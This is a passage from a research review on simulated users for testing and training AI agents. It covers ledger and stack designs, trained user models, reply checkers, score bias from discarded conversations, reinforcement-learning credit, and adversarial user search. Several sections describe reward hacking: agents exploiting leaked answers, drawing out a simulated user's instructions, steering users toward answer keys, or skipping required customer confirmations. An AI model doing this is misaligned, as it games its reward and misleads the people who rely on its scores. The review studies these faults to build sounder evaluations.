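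An outside test by Zheng and colleagues was less favourable. They compared plain users with ledger users for six models in the shop, airline and MultiWOZ tasks. A judging model looked for twelve kinds of error in four groups, and the score was the harmonic mean of the four groups' pass rates, so a low rate in one group sharply lowered the score. The ledger user scored below the plain one in 14 of 18 comparisons. In the shop it broke its constraints somewhat less often (39% of conversations instead of 45%), but it invented details more often (25% instead of 16%) and more of its conversations stalled. Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and may not have tuned the ledger user as carefully as its inventors would.

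### A stack with dormant rules

The rival method brings back the 2007 simulator's agenda, a stack of things still to say, but now a language model operates it. At each turn, the model first calls a few fixed operations: push a new item, remove a finished one, modify one, or wait. It then writes the reply with the updated stack in view. The model never rewrites the whole record in free text, so it has one less chance to garble the record.

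Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 turns the goal into a profile and a list of tasks, and attaches each fallback to its task as a condition and an instruction. Yusuf's backlight fallback stays inactive until the agent reports that no keyboard meets all his wishes. This avoids the ledger's tendency to encourage leaks. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, similarly gives each of the user's intents a state and checks before every reply whether the conditions for the blocked intents now hold.

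In the shop, the stack raised the scores of all six models by 8 to 22 points and roughly halved the share of conversations with a broken constraint, to 22%. On MultiWOZ, where users without it already did well, it made little difference and lowered the scores of three models. Failures to apply "if this, then that" rules fell only from 13.7% to 11.7% of shop conversations. So the stack mostly helps a simulated user keep track of what is left to do, and the model still has to detect when a condition has come true. If the first step misreads the goal or removes an item too early, no later step checks for the error.

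A better-behaved user can raise or lower the agent's score. With the largest user model, the agent's success rate rose from 50% to 64% on the shop tasks but fell from 47% to 42% on the airline tasks. A user that keeps to its goal prevents undeserved failures, but it also stops giving the hints and concessions that led to some undeserved passes. Even with the stack, the user broke at least one rule in 33.6% of the agent's successes, compared with 48% to 61% for the other users.

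### Models trained to play users

Two calls per turn are costly with a large model, so Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to operate the stack. They based its reward on GPT-5.1's scoring of each step against a list of yes-or-no checks, rather than on the agent's success, because a user can make the agent succeed by revealing everything. The trained model scored 85.8 on the shop tasks. Without training, the same model scored 72.5 with the stack and 50.3 as a plain user, while a plain user with 235 billion parameters scored 73.1. The trained model also did well on the airline tasks, which were not in its training. Fine-tuning on examples alone stopped improving at about 20,000 samples and never caught up with reinforcement learning.

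Zheng and colleagues also trained ledger users of the same size. These users scored 54.3 in the shop after fine-tuning and 62.0 after reinforcement learning, but users trained with ordinary fine-tuning and no ledger scored 62.3.

Other recent work trains for realism at the same time, which can pull against keeping to the goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, started with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. It sounded natural but wandered off its task. They then applied group-relative training with the reward

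r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the user copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role, and the other terms then don't count. Coverage is the share of the goal the user has conveyed. The termination term adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after saying everything and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the user's messages as written by a real person.

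When the classifier stayed fixed, the user model exploited it within 75 training steps, receiving the full naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations.

The finished model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. "Valid" means that the user ended the conversation properly, avoided the basic faults, conveyed at least 80% of the goal and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. When the goal had seven parts, the rate dropped to 12.6%. These goals were ordinary chatbot requests. An 80% threshold would be too lax for a shop task, where one missing detail can make the target unreachable. The training also hides some details from the user model and rewards it for conveying them anyway.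 This encourages variety in open-ended chat, but in a shop task it would reward the model for inventing details such as a postcode.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users with 4 and 9 billion parameters, partly on people's own accounts of why they had written each message. They then rewarded the models for showing thirteen difficult habits, such as revising requirements midway, while staying consistent with the task. They evaluate a simulated user by how hard it is to serve. On τ-bench, they report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82% to 84% of the time with three leading commercial models as the user. Its success rate was about 48% with untrained small models, and within about ten points of the human figure with specially trained ones.

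The human figure is the same as the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took it from there, some of the gap between people and commercial models comes from the stronger agent. Matching the human success rate is also different from keeping to the goal. People paid to play customers often misread their instructions, so a simulated user could match their rate by making as many mistakes.

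### A phone the customer has to look at

None of these methods stops a user from describing a situation that doesn't exist. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues make this harder by having the customer read and change a simulated phone through tools. If the agent asks John Smith what his status bar shows, the user model calls a tool, and ordinary code works out the answer from the phone's settings. If the agent asks him to switch off airplane mode, the user model calls another tool that changes the setting, and the next reading reflects the change. The agent can also affect the phone, for example by enabling roaming on John's account so that his phone can roam.

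The user's reports therefore come from data. The phone also limits what the user can leak. John only needs to be told that he has no service, so he can't reveal that airplane mode is on before he has looked.

The model playing John could probably diagnose the phone itself, leaving the agent nothing to do, so Barres and colleagues deliberately limited the user's tools to returning what an ordinary person could read off a screen. The user acts only when the agent asks. Building this took a second database, 30 functions and unit tests, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Telecom users made fewer errors than airline and shop users, but they still ended conversations too early.

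*VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents, extends the idea to other fields. A simulated student, for example, can log in, reschedule a test or launch an exam. But Barres and colleagues had not tried the idea in the airline and shop settings, and it suits only part of a shopper's goal.

Facts are the easiest part of a simulated user to keep consistent. A simulated shopper could look them up when asked, using a simulated inbox with the order confirmation or a wallet with the cards on file. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* partly does this by listing the customer's facts separately, though when they are used still depends on the model playing the customer. An inbox might prevent many of the invented details that annotators found in the airline conversations.

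A simulated user's wishes are harder to keep fixed than a fact like signal strength, which the user can read from a device and which has one correct value whoever checks it. Whether a keyboard with quiet switches is "similar" to a clicky one depends on what Yusuf cares about, and the only record of that is a sentence in his instructions. An author could store the sentence in a table and give the simulated user a tool to look it up, but the model would still have to compare it with the agent's offer.

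The environment also doesn't stop a user from agreeing to an offer that conflicts with its goal. The customer who should insist on a refund to the card can accept store credit by writing "that's fine". An author could prevent this by making acceptance a tool call that returns an error if the offer conflicts with the goal, but that only works for offers the author has foreseen. The conditional rules that Shi and colleagues wrote for their bank customers and the decision trees that Bogavelli and colleagues give their callers also cover only the choices that somebody thought of in advance.

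### Vetting each reply

A checker can also read the user's message before the agent does. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a second model checks whether each message sticks to the issue, follows the planned steps, suits the user's role and is clear enough to act on. If a message fails, the checker gives a reason and the user model rewrites it.

*ToolTurns* (2026) measures the effect of such a loop. Its checker flagged 543 of 1,272 user messages (42.7%), and a fixer rewrote nearly all of them. In the rewritten messages, the number of detected defects fell by 41%, from 335 to 197. In blind comparisons, raters preferred the rewrite in 76 of 120 cases, clearly more than chance. The improvement came from messages that had ignored the context, repeated something or failed to move the task along. Raters had no clear preference when a message had been flagged for stock phrasing,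 the most common reason for flagging. The rewrites made no detectable difference to scores for whole dialogues.

Zheng and colleagues found little benefit either. Adding a verification step to the plain user raised its score by about one point on average over their 18 comparisons. In the shop, having the user reflect on its reply lowered the score of all six models.

The reason may be that the worst errors are hard to see in a single message. A checker can catch a customer who accepts store credit, but when a customer never mentions a constraint, every message may look fine.

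*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for agents that answer questions about hospital records. One model checks each of the simulated user's replies before it is sent, and another reviews the whole conversation afterwards. Of the errors that got through the first check and forced a rerun, 41.8% were omitted conditions and 19.5% were premature endings. Lee and colleagues also noticed that correcting one error could introduce another, because the model could not satisfy all its instructions at once. With small models, the simulated user and the final reviewer together cost less than a cent per task.

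### Discarding bad conversations

The final review can also be used to correct mistakes. Lee and colleagues rerun any conversation in which the user broke its instructions, and include the reviewer's explanation in the next attempt so that the user can avoid the mistake. Bogavelli and colleagues also rerun faulty calls. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* uses a similar test to keep deliberately difficult users on their goals.

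The review must not depend on whether the agent succeeded. If reviewers looked only at failures, they would remove the undeserved ones but keep passes that resulted from a leak, so scores could only go up. Lee and colleagues avoid this by rerunning faulty conversations regardless of outcome.

A subtler bias arises when the simulated user goes wrong more often with some agents than with others. Suppose two equally good agents would each complete 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones with an error-free user, or 70% of an even mix. The first agent is concise, and its users go wrong in 5% of conversations. The second asks for one detail at a time, which makes conversations on hard tasks longer, so its users go wrong in 40% of those but only 5% of the easy ones. If faulty conversations are discarded, the first agent still scores 70%. The second scores 74.5% because most of its discarded conversations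 are on hard tasks. Of every 100 conversations, 47.5 easy and 30 hard ones remain, with about 58 successes among them.

Rerunning each discarded task restores the balance between easy and hard tasks, but the same bias can arise between runs of one task. Suppose the second agent works neatly in half its runs of a task and clumsily in the other half. It succeeds in 90% of the neat runs and 30% of the clumsy ones, so its true success rate is 60%. If the simulated user makes a mistake in 5% of the neat runs and 40% of the clumsy ones, the success rate among the valid runs is 67%, however often the tester repeats the task.

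An agent whose questions confuse a simulated customer might well confuse a real one, so discarding those conversations can also hide a fault in the agent. But if the user simply ignored its instructions, keeping the conversation would be unfair to the agent. A reviewer who checks only whether the user broke its instructions can't tell which happened.

Invalid conversations can have only a small effect on a benchmark's scores. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants with many kinds of simulated user, audited 8,115 conversations and judged 621 (7.7%) invalid. Keeping only the valid conversations that had run to completion changed the 20 models' scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points and left their ranking almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.99). Shifts of that size could still change the order of two models a point or two apart.

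The risk grows with the share of conversations discarded, so the strictness of the review matters. If Zheng and colleagues discarded every conversation in which a plain user broke any rule, they would lose about half of the agent's successes. Discarding only those with errors that could have changed the outcome reduces the loss.

Testers can also publish the share of conversations they discarded for each agent, along with two scores, one counting all the discarded conversations as failures and the other counting them as successes. For the long-winded agent in the first example, these scores are 58% and 80%. The true score of 70% lies between them, and the range is too wide to rely on the 74.5%.

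## What happens when agents are trained against these users?

In training, the end-state check supplies a reward of 1 or 0, which determines which of the agent's choices become more probable. A wrong result therefore changes the agent's behavior, whereas in a benchmark it changes only a score, and a reader who knows the error rate can allow for that. The finished model contains no record of which habits came from wrong results.

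### One wrong verdict among eight

Suppose an agent has mastered a shop task and attempts it eight times in group-relative training. Each time, it correctly offers the two refunds the policy allows: to the original card or as store credit. In seven attempts, the simulated user chooses the card, as its hidden goal requires. In the eighth, the user contradicts that goal and takes the credit, so the database doesn't match the target.

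The average reward is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The credits are therefore

(1 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ +0.38 for each of the seven successes,

(0 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65 for the blameless failure.

The failed attempt receives a penalty seven times as large as the credit for any one success. If the user had made no error, all eight rewards would be 1, every credit would be zero, and the comparison would produce no update. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the user's messages and the tool results out of the update, as is usual, so the whole penalty falls on the agent's messages and tool calls, even though they were as good as those in the other seven attempts.

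When one attempt in a group of n fails, its credit is −√(n − 1), so the same error in a group of 16 receives a credit of −3.87. If the user independently spoils 2% of attempts, the rate that Shi and colleagues found in their simulated bank, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one spoiled attempt. At the 12% rate that Barres and colleagues found in the shop, 64% do. Once the agent has mastered a task, only groups with a spoiled attempt still change the agent.

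A simulated user's errors mostly just slow learning if they are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, because they penalise good and bad habits alike and the penalties largely cancel out over many groups. Errors provoked by the agent's good behaviour are more dangerous. For example, Chen and colleagues noticed that weaker simulated users often take a clarifying question to mean that the task is finished, and end the conversation.

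The same thing can happen with confirmations. Suppose that in four of eight attempts the agent asks for the explicit yes the policy requires, and in the other four it makes the change without asking. The user hangs up on one of the four requests. All the other attempts succeed, because the end-state check can't detect a missing yes. The attempts with a request then receive an average credit of −0.38, and those without one receive +0.38. If this happens often enough, the agent learns to stop asking.

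A leak causes the opposite error. If it lets one of eight attempts succeed, that attempt receives +2.65, which reinforces whatever the agent did to obtain the leak. A wrong answer key has a similar effect. If all eight attempts are correct, they all fail and the agent learns nothing, but if one attempt breaks the policy and happens to match the key, it receives +2.65.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) documents incorrect rewards when training agents on command-line tasks without simulated users. Some agents earned the full reward by exploiting leaked answers or missing checks. Some correct solutions earned nothing because the reference answer was wrong or a test accepted only one implementation.

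### How four systems train their agents

MUA-RL (Zhao et al.), CoVe (Chen et al.), SENTINEL (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) and MIMESIS (Phan et al.) all use group-relative training with a simulated user, but they get their tasks and rewards in different ways.

| | Source of the goals | User in reinforcement learning | Reward | Attempts per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL | The 165 original τ-bench tasks | GPT-4o | 1 if the database is right, otherwise 0 | 8 |
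| CoVe | Requirements sampled from a made-up database, then blurred | Qwen3-235B | Share of requirements met, with a deduction for redundant actions | 16 |
| SENTINEL | Requests written from tool calls that a model has already carried out | Qwen3-235B, using the best of several candidate replies | 1 if the database and the required facts are right, with deductions for bad conduct | 8 |
| MIMESIS | Five existing environments, one of them based on τ-bench | MIMESIS-9B or GPT-5.5 | Each environment's own | 8 |

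Zhao and colleagues dropped the part of τ-bench's reward that searches the agent's messages for required facts, because they found that it interfered with learning the right tool calls. Under their version, an agent that returned Mei Davis's water bottle would get the full reward without telling her what either option would save. They also used the original answer keys, which *SABER* later found to be wrong for many airline tasks. On Ethan Martin's task, for example, an agent gets the reward only if it sends him the $150 certificate that the policy forbids.

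CoVe uses its check in two ways. For supervised training, a large model plays the agent, and Chen and colleagues keep only the conversations that meet every requirement without a redundant action. A smaller model then learns to imitate them. For reinforcement learning, the same score becomes the reward. If the simulated user makes an error that ruins a conversation, the filter discards it in the supervised stage, wasting only computing time, but in reinforcement learning the agent is penalized for it.

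In SENTINEL, Wang and colleagues generate new tasks from the agent's failures. At regular intervals, a language model reads a sample of recent attempts and looks for recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product. Another model then writes up to ten new tasks that target those mistakes. It starts from tool calls that have already run successfully, so each task's required end state is reachable.

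This loop could also amplify the simulated user's errors. The instructions for the analysis suggest twelve categories of failure, from wrong arguments to excessive caution, and all of them are agent errors. If a simulated user keeps hanging up early, the analysis may record this as a missing action by the agent, which may lead to more tasks of the same kind. Wang and colleagues also discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, since the agent learns nothing from them, but they keep a group with seven successes and one failure even if the simulated user caused the failure.

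None of the filters described for reinforcement learning removes an attempt because the user broke its instructions. Doing so would be simple in the example above. Without the spoiled attempt, the other seven all have a reward of 1, so there is no update. The filter would also have to remove successes that depend on a leak, or it would only bias the rewards upward.

### What the training achieved

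The success rates below are all percentages from τ²-bench. "Supervised" means imitating example conversations, and "RL" means reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

| Training | Agent model | Test | Untrained | RL only | Supervised only | Supervised, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL | Qwen3-32B | Shop | 50.2 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| MUA-RL | Qwen3-32B | Airline | 23.5 | 41.0 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
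| MUA-RL | Qwen3-32B | Telecom | 24.8 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| CoVe | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Shop and airline | 32.6 | 40.7 | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, general tasks | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Shop | 66.4 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| SENTINEL | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Shop | 66.4 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every untrained model, so the reward is useful despite its faults. The large MUA-RL gains in the shop and airline domains are partly due to the agent having trained on the original versions of those tasks. Telecom is a better test of general skill because the agent had not trained on it, and there the gain over the untrained model was only 3.5 points. Chen et al. and Wang et al. kept the training databases separate from the test databases, which makes their gains more convincing.

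In two rows of the table, supervised training improved an agent and reinforcement learning then made it worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the simulated user. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, played the customer in their supervised data, but cost limited them to Qwen3-235B for reinforcement learning. They argue that the agent adapted to that one model's quirks and lost some of its general skill.

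They have some evidence that the weaker user was a problem. When they generated the supervised data, the same agent model succeeded in 74.0% of conversations with Gemini 3 Pro as the customer and 38.7% with Qwen3-235B. If the two users differed only in how often they ruined a conversation, Qwen3-235B ruined nearly half of those that would have succeeded with Gemini. Gemini may also have helped the agent more than a customer should, so the true share of ruined conversations could be lower.

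But Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with a better user, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks could also explain the decline. Their agent also got worse after supervised training, falling from 74.3% to 68.1% when they trained it on general tasks. It improved to 78.1% when they used tasks aimed at its weaknesses, with the same model playing the user. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on the general tasks led the agent to make repetitive tool calls or exploit an imperfect reward.

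### Changing only the user

Phan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how the choice of simulated user affects the trained agent. They trained a Qwen3-8B agent twice with the same method and tasks, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B. They then tested both agents in eight environments with nine other models playing the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with each of the nine test users.

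The advantage is much less clear in customer service. In the environment based on τ-bench, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with five test users, the same with two and worse with two. It averaged 15.6%, compared with 14.1% for the other agent. Two of the five improvements amount to a single task out of 165. The clearest gain came in the FunctionGym environment, where the average score rose from about 6 to about 21.

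This experiment isolates the choice of user, but not how well the user keeps to its goal. Phan and colleagues designed MIMESIS to resemble real people, and they show a case where it overdoes this. Aarav Anderson wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one, and his instructions describe him as a private person who shares information only when absolutely necessary. A human participant in this role asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, and then gave them. MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer, so the agent could not make the exchange. In training, this would be another failure that wasn't the agent's fault.

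Phan and colleagues also used the private reasoning that the simulated user writes before each message. A coaching model turns this reasoning and the user's next message into advice on the agent's previous reply, and training favours the words that look better given that advice. The average score rose further, to 31.1, but the score on the τ-bench tasks fell back to 14.3%, almost level with the agent trained with GPT-5.5. The quality of the advice depends on how accurately the user's reasoning reflects its goal, but Phan and colleagues don't test whether this explains the drop.

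*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) changes the user in a more controlled way, keeping the task and the reward the same but passing only part of the user's reply to the agent. An agent trained this way served uncommunicative users no better than one trained with complete replies, whether the training used incomplete replies throughout, mixed them with complete ones or introduced them gradually. The missing parts include information that the reward depends on, so the agent cannot learn from some failures what it should have done.

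### What an agent could learn to exploit

An agent exploits its simulated user when it earns rewards through the user's faults instead of by serving the user well. Measuring those faults before training gives only limited protection. *Memphis* (2026) builds a simulated task from a model's attempt at the real one. It includes a proof that a simulator's errors affect an agent's score in proportion to how often the agent reaches the situations where they occur. Training changes how often the agent reaches those situations. If the agent earns more whenever the user gives in, it will learn to make the user give in more often, and a fault that was rare at the start can become common.

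Agents exploit faulty rewards in training. In the command-line tasks of *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, they took advantage of leaked answers and missing checks, but those tasks had no simulated user to manipulate.

Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that training on success alone could teach agents to seek out rule-breaking by simulated users. They examined successes in which the user had broken its rules. In many, the user had revealed important information too early, including later steps of the task, or had compromised unconditionally when the agent struggled. They observed this while testing agents, not training them.

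How well a fixed target state protects against exploitation depends on the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Does an exact target block it? |
|---|---|
| Steering the user towards a different, easier outcome | Yes, if the outcome leaves different records |
| Steering the user towards the recorded outcome when the goal is vague | No |
| Drawing out the user's instructions | No |
| Guessing a detail instead of asking for it | Only if the guess is wrong |
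| Making the right change without the required yes | No |
| Doing nothing | Only if the target differs from the starting state |

If the target requires a refund to the card, an agent earns no reward for persuading the customer to take store credit instead. This is an advantage over rewards from a judging model. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, a system that generates training tasks, point out that such rewards may teach an agent to hold convincing conversations without making the right change.

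Partial credit weakens this protection. CoVe rewards the share of requirements met, and it instructs the simulated user that requirements may be "adjusted or compromised" during the conversation. An agent that talked the user out of the hardest of four requirements and met the other three could still earn most of the reward. That is more than it would earn by attempting all four and meeting two, though less than by meeting all four.

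When the user's goal is vague, training rewards the agent for steering the user toward the answer key. Suppose a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two, and only one matches the key. Zhao and colleagues went through their 165 tasks 25 times with eight attempts each, so the agent had 200 attempts at every task in which to learn which card to suggest. A customer who would accept either card will agree to the suggestion, so the agent appears to have become better at service when it has only memorised the answer key.

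Checking the final database against a fixed target doesn't penalize an agent for drawing out the user's instructions, because the database ends up the same however the agent learned what to do. Asking for all the relevant details at once is good practice, since it saves time with real customers too, but asking a user to recite its instructions only works in simulation, because real customers have none. Huo and colleagues showed that ordinary simulated users often answer questions they should refuse, so an agent could well discover this trick by trial and error. The simulated user can't reveal order numbers or prices that aren't in its instructions, which limits the reward the trick can earn on tasks where the agent has to work these out.

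Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, found that checks on correctness and efficiency both miss agents that invent personal details they should have asked for. When generating example conversations for agents that operate websites, they therefore also check whether the agent consulted the user where it should have, and keep only conversations that pass all three checks. They use supervised training, but the consultation check could also be part of a reward.

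Broken rules also have partial remedies. Wang and colleagues deduct 0.5 from the reward if the agent changes anything before identifying the customer. Zeng and colleagues build the policy into the database, which rejects forbidden changes. Neither method catches an agent that makes a change without the customer's final confirmation, because the deduction covers only identification and the database doesn't record whether the customer agreed.

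An agent that did nothing would have scored particularly well in MUA-RL. Zhu and colleagues' tests suggest that it would earn the reward on at least 31 of the 165 tasks once the required facts no longer count, including 20 of the 50 airline tasks. Qwen3-32B completed only 18.5% of those airline tasks before training, so it could have roughly doubled its reward on them by doing nothing.

The training records show no sign of this. Conversations grew longer at first and then settled at 21 to 23 turns, and the agent transferred fewer customers to a human. Its success rate on the original shop tasks also rose from 47.6% to 72.6%, although doing nothing rarely succeeds on those tasks.

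Testing an agent with users it did not meet in training can expose some exploits, because a trick that depends on one model's quirks should stop working. Phan and colleagues' nine test users make this a fairly strong test. Zhao and colleagues trained with GPT-4o and tested with GPT-4.1, a closely related model that may share many of its quirks. But a trick that works on any agreeable language model would still work on an unrelated one, so researchers have to test the trained agent with people to expose it, as a study that Phan and colleagues cite did with 283 participants.

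## How difficult can a simulated user be made without changing its goal?

A simulated customer can be rude, vague or slow to give details and still want exactly what its instructions describe. If the agent fails with such a customer, the failure still counts against the agent. But if the customer starts to want something else, or gives up something it should insist on, a low score is not evidence about the agent.

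### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed four kinds of difficult behaviour by hand, drawing on marketing research and logs of real chats with language models. They start from a cooperative customer with two safeguards. One model tracks which pieces of the goal the customer has conveyed, and another blocks the stop signal while the agent still has something to do. Further modules then make the customer difficult:

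- Unavailable services: a language model reads the list of the agent's tools and adds three wishes that none of them can fulfil, such as a window seat on a train.
- Digressions: the customer mixes in remarks about unrelated interests, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience: the customer may lash out when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the facts and still hasn't finished. The chance starts at 50% and rises by ten points with each such event.
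- Incomplete messages: the customer writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message that breaks off in the middle. The tracker marks the missing part as not yet conveyed, so the customer brings it up again.

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 MultiWOZ bookings, four times each. These are the agents' average success rates in percent:

| Customer | τ-bench | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
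| Cooperative | 29.7 | 61.0 |
| Unavailable services | 26.7 | 54.1 |
| Digressions | 22.7 | 46.6 |
| Impatience | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| Incomplete messages | 27.8 | 49.5 |

Digressions did the most harm, partly because the agent had only 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano often ignored the small talk, drew complaints and ran out of steps. Impatient customers made all five agents apologise far more, which also uses up steps.

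Digressions, impatience and incomplete messages change only how the customer communicates. A capable agent can answer a remark about travel and book the train in the same message, put up with an insult, and ask what "Book train, 2" means.

Requests for unavailable services are a borderline case, because they change the text of the goal but not the target end state. Adding them is fair if the customer treats them as optional, and in the published example they begin with "if possible". But a language model writes these requests, and it might write one that the tools can fulfill. A helpful agent would then change the database and miss the target. Also, if the policy tells agents to transfer any customer whose request they can't handle, the correct response might be a transfer, and the original booking would never happen.

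Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks in which a transfer to a human is the correct outcome. Agents transferred difficult customers far too often, so they could have passed these tasks for the wrong reason.

Only instructing a model to be difficult has little effect. GPT-4.1-mini was tested on τ-bench with customers who showed two difficult behaviours at once. When the behaviours were only described in the customer's instructions, its success rate was 39% to 45%, no lower than with that method's cooperative customer. With the separate modules, its success rate was 34% to 41%, compared with 45.5% for the cooperative customer.

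### A search for the hardest customer

Behaviours designed by hand cover only the difficulties that somebody thought of. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio search for difficulties automatically, separately for each task and agent. Their system, StressSim, divides the user into three parts, and GPT-5.4-nano plays them all:

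1. The goal tracker, based on Mehri and colleagues' ledger, splits the goal into sub-goals and labels each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or a user error.
2. The turn planner reads the conversation and the ledger, and decides what the user should do next. It chooses which facts to give, what to ask, which tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to end the conversation.
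3. The utterance generator writes the message from this plan alone, without seeing the conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These describe tactics, such as revealing a fallback late, and may not contain facts from the task.

A conversation has to pass a validity test. First, the user must have stated, confirmed or agreed to every fact the agent needs before the agent supplied it. Second, a judging model must find the user natural, consistent with itself, willing to let the task progress, not excessively repetitive, and still seeking its goal. The planner's instructions then receive the score

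R = −(S<sub>1</sub> + … + S<sub>m</sub>)/m − β(1 − C),

where S<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one, and β is 5. If the agent completes one of two sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the score is −0.5. If it completes neither, the score is 0, the best possible. If it completes neither but the conversation is invalid, the score is −5.

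The search begins with a small set of instructions and tries each in one conversation. A language model then rewrites the best valid ones, based on which sub-goals failed and what problems the validity test found. The best of the old and new instructions go into the next round. The search uses 20 conversations per task.

Sharma and colleagues also varied β, and report a pass^4 of 0.42 at β = 10 and 0.34 at β = 2. They interpret the difference as a trade-off between validity and difficulty, but it is probably mostly chance. A valid conversation never scores below −1 and an invalid one never scores above −β, so with one conversation per candidate, every β above 1 ranks the candidates identically. The size of this gap suggests that similar gaps elsewhere in the results are weak evidence of real differences.

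### What the agents lost

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks from each domain and repeated each task until they had five valid conversations, with at most 15 retries. Each cell below gives the result with a standard user, then with StressSim. The last column is the share of conversations that were valid on the first attempt.

| Domain | Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 | Valid at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
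| Shop | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.268 → 0.240 | 0.556 → 0.436 | 0.076 → 0 | 86% → 90% |
| Shop | Kimi K2.6 | 0.552 → 0.272 | 0.840 → 0.592 | 0.320 → 0 | 90% → 92% |
| Shop | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.588 → 0.384 | 0.788 → 0.668 | 0.320 → 0.100 | 96% → 100% |
| Shop | GPT-5.6-sol | 0.480 → 0.332 | 0.704 → 0.632 | 0.296 → 0.112 | 96% → 100% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.096 → 0.104 | 0.252 → 0.204 | 0 → 0 | 98% → 94% |
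| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.408 → 0.348 | 0.552 → 0.680 | 0.200 → 0.072 | 92% → 94% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.380 → 0.288 | 0.568 → 0.512 | 0.244 → 0.076 | 100% → 92% |

In the shop, pass^4 fell by 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 62% for GPT-5.6-sol. Their single-attempt success rates fell about half as much, by 35% and 31%, because pass^4 magnifies any loss of reliability. Even so, chance would rarely produce drops this large with 50 tasks.

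The search may not have caused the whole drop. The standard user is a single model with the goal in its instructions, and Sharma and colleagues report no results for the three-part user before any search. Some of the difficulty may come from the three-part design, in which the generator writes without seeing the conversation.

They also retested Shim and colleagues' four customers. Digressions no longer hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash in the shop, where it succeeded 62.0% of the time with them and 58.8% without. On MultiWOZ, the hardest customer for Gemini was the one whose goal includes extra wishes for unavailable services. This customer cut its pass^4 from 0.916 to 0.160, while StressSim cut it only to 0.620. Sharma and colleagues object that this customer preserves its goal less well. Only 80% and 84% of its first attempts were valid with the other two agents, but 98% were valid with Gemini.

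### Were the tasks still solvable?

If a customer makes a task impossible, every agent fails it. Sharma and colleagues' transfer test therefore helps show whether the simulated customers are fair, although they used it to find out whether agents share weaknesses. Planner instructions found against GPT-5.4-nano lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 in the shop from 0.320 to 0.184. But GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.296 with the standard user, 0.264 with those instructions and 0.304 with the ones found against Gemini 3.8 Flash, so neither set can have made many tasks impossible.

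Only instructions found by searching against GPT-5.6-sol itself lowered its score to 0.112. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each agent needs its own search. They do not report testing these instructions with another agent, which would have shown whether another agent could still succeed.

The pass@4 figures help to fill this gap, because a single success shows that an agent can reach the target with that customer. GPT-5.6-sol's pass@4 in the shop fell only from 0.704 to 0.632, so most of the tasks it could do before were still possible. Kimi K2.6's fell from 0.840 to 0.592, and the tasks it lost may be impossible or just hard. A tester could try each set of planner instructions with several agents and drop any set under which no agent ever succeeds. The second agent used to estimate regret in mazes serves the same purpose, since its success shows that a maze can be solved.

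### Who checks that the goal stayed the same?

A program checks the final state, but a language model decides whether the customer was valid. To test this judge, two people labelled 100 conversations, about half of which it had rejected. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether the user had given every needed fact, kappa was 0.34 between the judge and one annotator, 0.74 between the judge and the other, and 0.53 between the two annotators.

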